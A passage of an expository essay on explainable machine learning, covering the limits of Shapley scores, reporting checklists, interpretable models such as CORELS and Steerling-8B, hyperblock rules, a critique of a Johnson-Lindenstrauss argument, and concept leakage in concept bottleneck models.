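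A relevant feature can also score zero. In another of their rules, the third feature is a switch that determines whether the output equals the first or the second feature. When all three are 1, the output is 1. The second feature and the switch are together sufficient to guarantee that output, so the switch is relevant. But learning the switch's value lowers the average output by 0.25 if only the first feature is already known, and raises it by 0.25 if only the second is known. These effects cancel out, so the switch scores zero.

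Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from three upwards, there are rules in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score. In one four-feature rule, the irrelevant feature has the largest score, 0.17, while the others each have −0.12. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading scores in practical, publicly available classifiers.

Whether this refutes Shapley scores depends on what people use them for. The applicant's savings have no effect on the refusal, but they affect what she needs to do next. With savings, a regular income would be enough for approval, but without them she would also need a guarantor. The score of 0.083 reflects the effect of savings in other cases such as these. It becomes misleading if the bank presents it as a reason for this decision, or if she concludes that more savings could have reversed it.

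A simple search can find a sufficient set. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four yes/no features that outputs 0 when all four are 0. The search starts with all four fixed at 0. The output stays at 0 when the first feature varies, so the search drops that feature. The output can change if the second, third or fourth varies as well, so the search keeps those three.

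This takes only one check per feature, but each check must cover every combination of the features that are free to vary. If 10 of 30 yes/no features are fixed, there are more than a million combinations. Software for logical reasoning can often avoid testing each one, but Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that the amount of computation required remains a drawback. The software also needs a full description of the model, so an outsider who can only submit applications cannot use it.

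The other limitation is the size of exact explanations. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, warn that they may be too complex for people to understand and take too much computation to produce. A list of 40 conditions can be correct and still not help a refused applicant. The guarantee also covers people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and excluding them can make the list longer.

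Asher and colleagues prefer counterfactuals because they are shorter, but require that an adequate explanation also reveal unfair biases. A sufficient set does not automatically meet this requirement, because one decision may have several such sets and a bank could still withhold one that includes sex.

### Stating the assumptions

If two reasonable choices can give the card a score of zero or 0.25, a reader needs to know which one the analyst made. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their ten-item checklist for reporting such choices with SHAP scores for a credit model:

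| What to report | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | An ensemble of decision trees; the probability of default |
| What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| Baseline or reference data | 1,000 records from the training data |
| How the method treats missing features | It fills them in independently |
| Path or sampling procedure | An exact calculation for trees |
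| Mathematical properties | The scores add up to the difference from the baseline, among others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| Result of a randomization test | The scores change almost completely |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | An error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated (0.71), so the scores understate their joint effect |

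The first item matters because a model has more than one output to explain. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.5. If income raises an applicant's chance from 0.6 to 0.9, it adds 0.3 to the probability but doesn't change the decision, because the bank would approve the applicant at 0.6 too.

The baseline can even change a score's sign. An income of £40,000 may count in an applicant's favour if the baseline is no income, but against her if the baseline is an average income of £50,000. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' scores. They do not regard this as a failure of the method, provided that the analyst states the baseline and does not present the result as the only correct one.

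The illustration also shows how easily someone can fill in the form while leaving out relevant information. It includes a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, although both are on the checklist. "No sampling error" is true only for the chosen 1,000 records, since another 1,000 could give different scores. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers less than the null-model workflow, which also includes checking whether other explanations fit equally well, and it has no item on whether the recipient understands the scores.

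Explanations would be more useful if they also stated any known limit on the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of the decision trees. Günther and colleagues showed that without such a limit, even exact SHAP scores allow no certain conclusion about how the model treats other applicants.

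## Can a model be built so that no separate explanation is needed?

Developers can also keep a model simple enough for people to read in full. Such an interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that developers should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her main example competes with COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrest. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this model:

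1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. But COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing an error. A defendant can check the short list himself, see that it treats young men differently from young women, and object.

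CORELS keeps the list short by minimising

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found it for this data in under a minute.

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, and calls the common belief that they must be a myth. In her work predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it let the team correct problems in the data. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how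 accurate interpretable models are for the same task.

Critics reply that such a model does not always exist. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites the view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable models in medicine, imagines two models for predicting cardiac arrest. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and detects 75 per cent of cases. The other combines hundreds of measurements in ways nobody can fully follow and detects 85 per cent. The paper responds that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may be true, but it does not help a hospital that still finds a gap after investing.

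People can also misread interpretable models. In the lending rule from the previous section, the bank approves anyone who has a regular income and either savings or a guarantor. A decision tree for this rule might ask about savings first and income second. An applicant with savings but no income would follow the path "has savings, no regular income, refuse", although her savings played no part in the refusal. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people read off interpretable models can contain any number of redundant conditions. It recommends computing an explanation without redundant conditions, which software can do very efficiently for decision trees and rule lists.

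### Tables, images and text

Recent results for large tables mostly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines were among the strongest at predicting numerical outcomes. These models learn a curve for each feature that shows how much each value adds to the score, then sum the contributions.

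*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine on health survey data. It scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best black box, a neural network called TabICL. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to process 88,413 people, and TabICL took more than 19 minutes. Huber and colleagues would still object to the explanation, because they extend their criticism of weighted sums to sums of curves like this model.

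Rudin's argument is now harder to defend for small tables. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial datasets, makes predictions for a new dataset from its labelled examples, without further training. According to *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), it achieves the best accuracy on small and moderately sized datasets. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that it often outperforms combinations of decision trees, but that its processing is opaque.

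Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) try to make networks of this kind partly readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, they replace the last layer with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. Suppose three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third defaulted. The predicted risk for a new applicant is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and a loan officer can look up all three borrowers. On 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing networks. The average is exactly how the network calculates its prediction, but the earlier layers remain opaque, so the officer cannot see why the network treats these borrowers as similar to the applicant.

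*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that is meant to be interpretable throughout. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched standard black-box models on some but not all.

Images and text are harder because their raw features mean little individually. A short rule about the brightness of one pixel, for example, would be readable but useless. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, accept that deep learning leads in computer vision but argue that it has no advantage on most other problems. They believe researchers can nearly always find an accurate interpretable model, even if it has to be a specially designed neural network.

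Language models are a hard test of that belief. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to design interpretable ones and sorts them by five principles, such as aligning a model's internal values with human concepts. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that its model can trace any output to words in the prompt, named concepts and training data.

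*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments, the performance lost to the readable design did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. But Steerling has only 8 billion parameters, while Gema and colleagues tested open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion. Steerling's results show that a readable language model can be useful, but not that one can match the most capable models.

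### Turning a weighted sum into rules

Kovalerchuk and colleagues want models that contain only the terms of the user's field. One of their proposals is to convert the weighted sums they reject into rules. Take the earlier model that puts an object in class 1 if 0.5 × length in decimetres + mass in kilograms is more than 10. On a graph of length against mass, the boundary between the classes is a sloping line. They replace the line with a staircase and turn each step into a rule. If each step is 4 decimetres wide and crosses the line at its midpoint, the rules are:

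| If the length is | put the object in class 1 if its mass is above |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 dm | 9 kg |
| 4 to 8 dm | 7 kg |
| 8 to 12 dm | 5 kg |
| 12 to 16 dm | 3 kg |
| 16 to 20 dm | 1 kg |

For an object 10 decimetres long with a mass of 7 kilograms, the explanation is the rule "length between 8 and 12 decimetres, and mass above 5 kilograms". Switching to metres turns 8 to 12 into 0.8 to 1.2 but doesn't change the rule's meaning. The user sees only the rule for her case, and the software can generate it when she needs it without storing the others.

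The staircase is a surrogate for the line, so it is sometimes wrong. An object with a length of 9 decimetres and a mass of 5.2 kilograms has a total of 4.5 + 5.2 = 9.7, which puts it in class 2, but the rule puts it in class 1. With these steps, the mass threshold can be wrong by up to 1 kilogram. Steps of 1 decimetre would reduce the maximum error to 0.25 kilograms but require 20 rules instead of five.

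The number of rules grows rapidly as features are added. With nine features, dividing eight of them into ten intervals each gives 10⁸, or 100 million, possible rules. Nobody could read them all, so users would learn about the model only one case at a time. The weighted sum also makes it obvious that a longer object can be lighter and still be in class 1, which a single rule doesn't show.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest that users check the rules for a random sample of cases. They note that a rule with 50 conditions would be too long to follow, even if every condition used familiar terms. For such rules, they would replace numbers with words, so that a set of thresholds for width, length and weight becomes "a large, light object", perhaps with a bucket as an example. This makes the explanation shorter but less exact.

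### Drawing a case with six features

The other part of their programme is visual. General Line Coordinates are a family of methods for drawing cases with many features on a flat surface without losing any of the values. One method groups the features into pairs. Suppose a case has the values 3, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 6. The pairs are (3, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 6), which give the points A, B and C:

```
6 |        C
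5 |
4 |    B
3 |
2 |            A
1 |
0 +----1---2---3
```

Arrows from A to B and from B to C complete the drawing. Anyone who knows how the features were paired can read all six values from it. An ordinary scatter plot of data with many features shows each case as a single dot, from which nobody could recover the six values.

The pairing affects what people notice. If the same case is paired as (2, 3), (1, 6) and (2, 4), the line goes up and then down, but in the drawing above it only goes up. A related version gives each pair its own axes, placed side by side. With hundreds of cases, the lines cover each other in either version, so Kovalerchuk and colleagues rely on software to find pairings and regions that separate the classes.

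### Hyperblock rules

A hyperblock is a box with one side for each feature. Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023), in *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, define it as all the cases for which

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ / 2 for every feature i,

where cᵢ is the centre of the box and Lᵢ its length along that feature. If the centre is an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, and the lengths are £10,000 and £4,000, the box contains everyone with an income from £25,000 to £35,000 and debts from £8,000 to £12,000. Every branch of a decision tree describes a hyperblock. A set of hyperblocks is more flexible than a tree, because its rules do not all have to start with the same question.

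The algorithm first puts each training case in its own box. It then merges boxes of the same class whenever the combined box would contain no case from another class. A later stage can allow a few cases from other classes, for instance up to 10 per cent, to produce fewer and larger boxes.

These rules are easy to read, but covering the last few cases can take many of them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making*, Recaido and Kovalerchuk (2022) applied hyperblocks to measurements of 150 iris flowers. Three hyperblocks covered 140 flowers, and the other ten needed six more.

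The method also sometimes departs from its own standard. If a new case falls outside every box, the algorithm classifies it by a vote of the nearest boxes. The explanation then depends on distance, a term Kovalerchuk and colleagues list as foreign to most fields.

*Full High-Dimensional Intelligible Learning in 2-D Lossless Visualization Space* (Kovalerchuk and Phan, 2023) uses a different type of box, drawn on a two-dimensional plot of the data. In one of its coordinate systems, a point's horizontal position is a running total of several features, so a box can limit a sum of unlike measurements, which the programme was meant to avoid. The rules also accumulate exceptions, because a later rule can apply only to cases outside the boxes of earlier ones. The paper reports 13 rules for a set of breast cancer data.

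### Results on breast cancer data

Most of these methods have been tested on the same public dataset, which gives nine measurements for each of 683 breast tumours, 444 benign and 239 malignant. The visual rule in the survey by Kovalerchuk and colleagues assigns a tumour to one class if its eighth and ninth measurements fall inside one rectangle and its sixth and seventh fall outside two others, and to the other class if not. The rule classifies 93.60 per cent of cases correctly.

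That figure is for all the data, including the cases used to find the rule, so it does not measure how well the rule would work for new patients. The rule is also not unusually accurate for its complexity. Hayes and Kovalerchuk found that a rule that calls a tumour benign if its sixth measurement is below 3 and its eighth is below 4, and malignant otherwise, is right for 93.85 per cent of the same cases.

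Cross-validation is a better guide to performance on new patients than testing a model on the data used to build it. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts and use each part to test a model built from the other nine. When Hayes and Kovalerchuk built and tested one hyperblock model on all 683 cases, it was wrong about only two, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. In tenfold cross-validation, different versions of the method averaged between 93.3 and 97.6 per cent, while an early type of decision tree averaged 92.9 per cent. The 97.6 per cent figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of 18 versions.

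The survey also reports 97.22 per cent in tenfold cross-validation for another method, which draws each tumour as a line and gives the picture to a convolutional neural network. The drawing preserves all nine measurements, but the network is a black box, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues list such networks as examples. A doctor who wanted to know why the network called a tumour malignant would still need a post hoc explanation, perhaps a heatmap over the drawn line. This result therefore does not show that a readable model can reach 97.22 per cent, although the best hyperblock version did slightly better.

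### The argument from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

Why not simply plot each case as one dot, as many programs do? Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that squeezing many features into two dimensions distorts the distances between cases, and support this with a theorem, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. As they print it, the lemma concerns m points and an error limit ε between 0 and 1. If the number of dimensions k satisfies

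k > 8 ln(m) / ε²,

then there is a way to map the points into k dimensions that changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

According to the survey, keeping errors to about 30 per cent requires more than 1,900 dimensions for ten points and more than 4,500 for 300 points. But with an ε of 0.3, the survey's own formula gives only about 205 dimensions for ten points (8 × 2.303 / 0.09) and about 507 for 300. An ε of 0.1 gives 1,842 and 4,563, so the survey's figures may be for an error limit of about 10 per cent.

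A more serious problem is that the lemma states how many dimensions are enough, not how many are necessary. Any two points fit on a line, any three on a flat surface and any four in ordinary space. Likewise, any ten points fit in nine dimensions with no distortion. The lemma is useful for compressing data because the number of dimensions it gives does not depend on the number of original features. With ε at 0.3, a million points need no more than about 1,230 dimensions, even if each has a billion features.

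Huber and colleagues repeated the argument in 2023, citing the lemma as proof that reducing the dimensions corrupts distances. Flat maps can distort distances, but for a simpler reason. Suppose four applicants have each supplied a different one of four required documents. Any two of them differ in exactly two documents, so all four are equally far apart. A flat map cannot show these equal distances. Three of the applicants can go at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the only point on the page equally far from all three is the centre, which is much closer to each corner than the corners are to each other. If the applicants go at the corners of a square instead, the diagonal pairs are 41 per cent further apart than the neighbouring ones.

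The survey is therefore right to warn that a cluster or an outlier on a flat map may not exist in the original data, and that people should check for it there. How much this matters depends on the data, since some datasets are already nearly flat. Drawing every case as a line preserves the values, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues acknowledge that lines hide each other much more than single dots do.

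### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

For text and images, researchers can build the user's vocabulary into the network itself. A concept bottleneck model first converts the input into scores for named concepts, then predicts the outcome from those scores. A bank's model might read an applicant's letters and bank statements, score "stable employment" and "regular saving" from 0 to 1, and calculate

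points = 10 × stable employment + 5 × regular saving,

approving anyone with at least 9. Developers train it with two goals. The concept scores should match labels that people have supplied, and the final prediction should be right.

Steerling-8B applies this idea to language. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Steerling scores each possible next token by adding the contributions of its concepts to a remainder that no concept accounts for. If the score is 5 and the named concepts contribute 2, they explain 40 per cent of it, and the developers can report the other 60 per cent as unexplained. Steerling was also trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to test its importance produces the kind of input it was trained on, unlike most removal tests.

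A commenter on *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is less of a worry for concepts with large contributions, because the score is a sum of the contributions, and changing one changes the score by the same amount. But this does not guarantee that each concept's label describes everything its value represents.

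When a concept's value also carries information that its label does not mention, researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose the bank trains its model on past decisions that favoured men. A man and a woman have identical work histories, and both deserve 0.6 for employment and 0.6 for saving. The model scores them like this:

| | Stable employment | Regular saving | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
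| Man | 0.63 | 0.60 | 6.3 + 3.0 = 9.3 | Approve |
| Woman | 0.57 | 0.60 | 5.7 + 3.0 = 8.7 | Refuse |

Both employment scores are close to the correct value, so the first training goal barely penalises the difference between them, while the second rewards it because sex helps to predict the past decisions. The bank tells the woman that her employment score was too low. She understands the words, the arithmetic is correct, and raising her score to 0.63 would have changed the decision. But the explanation misdescribes the model, because "stable employment" partly stands for her sex. The explanation is therefore a quasi-explanation in the broad sense, even though the model contains only familiar terms.

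Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a value labelled "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. They distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the attribution to predict the effect of changing a value correctly, from semantic faithfulness, which requires the label to describe what the value represents. Leakage can violate semantic faithfulness without affecting causal faithfulness, so changing the value and watching the output will not reveal the leakage.

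The bank could look for leakage by comparing the employment scores of men and women with the same work history. It could also round each score to 0 or 1, which would remove the small difference in the table, but sex could still determine which way borderline scores round, and the model might become less accurate. Either approach is manageable with two concepts, but with 33,000, developers would have to guess which labels might carry hidden information and what that information is.
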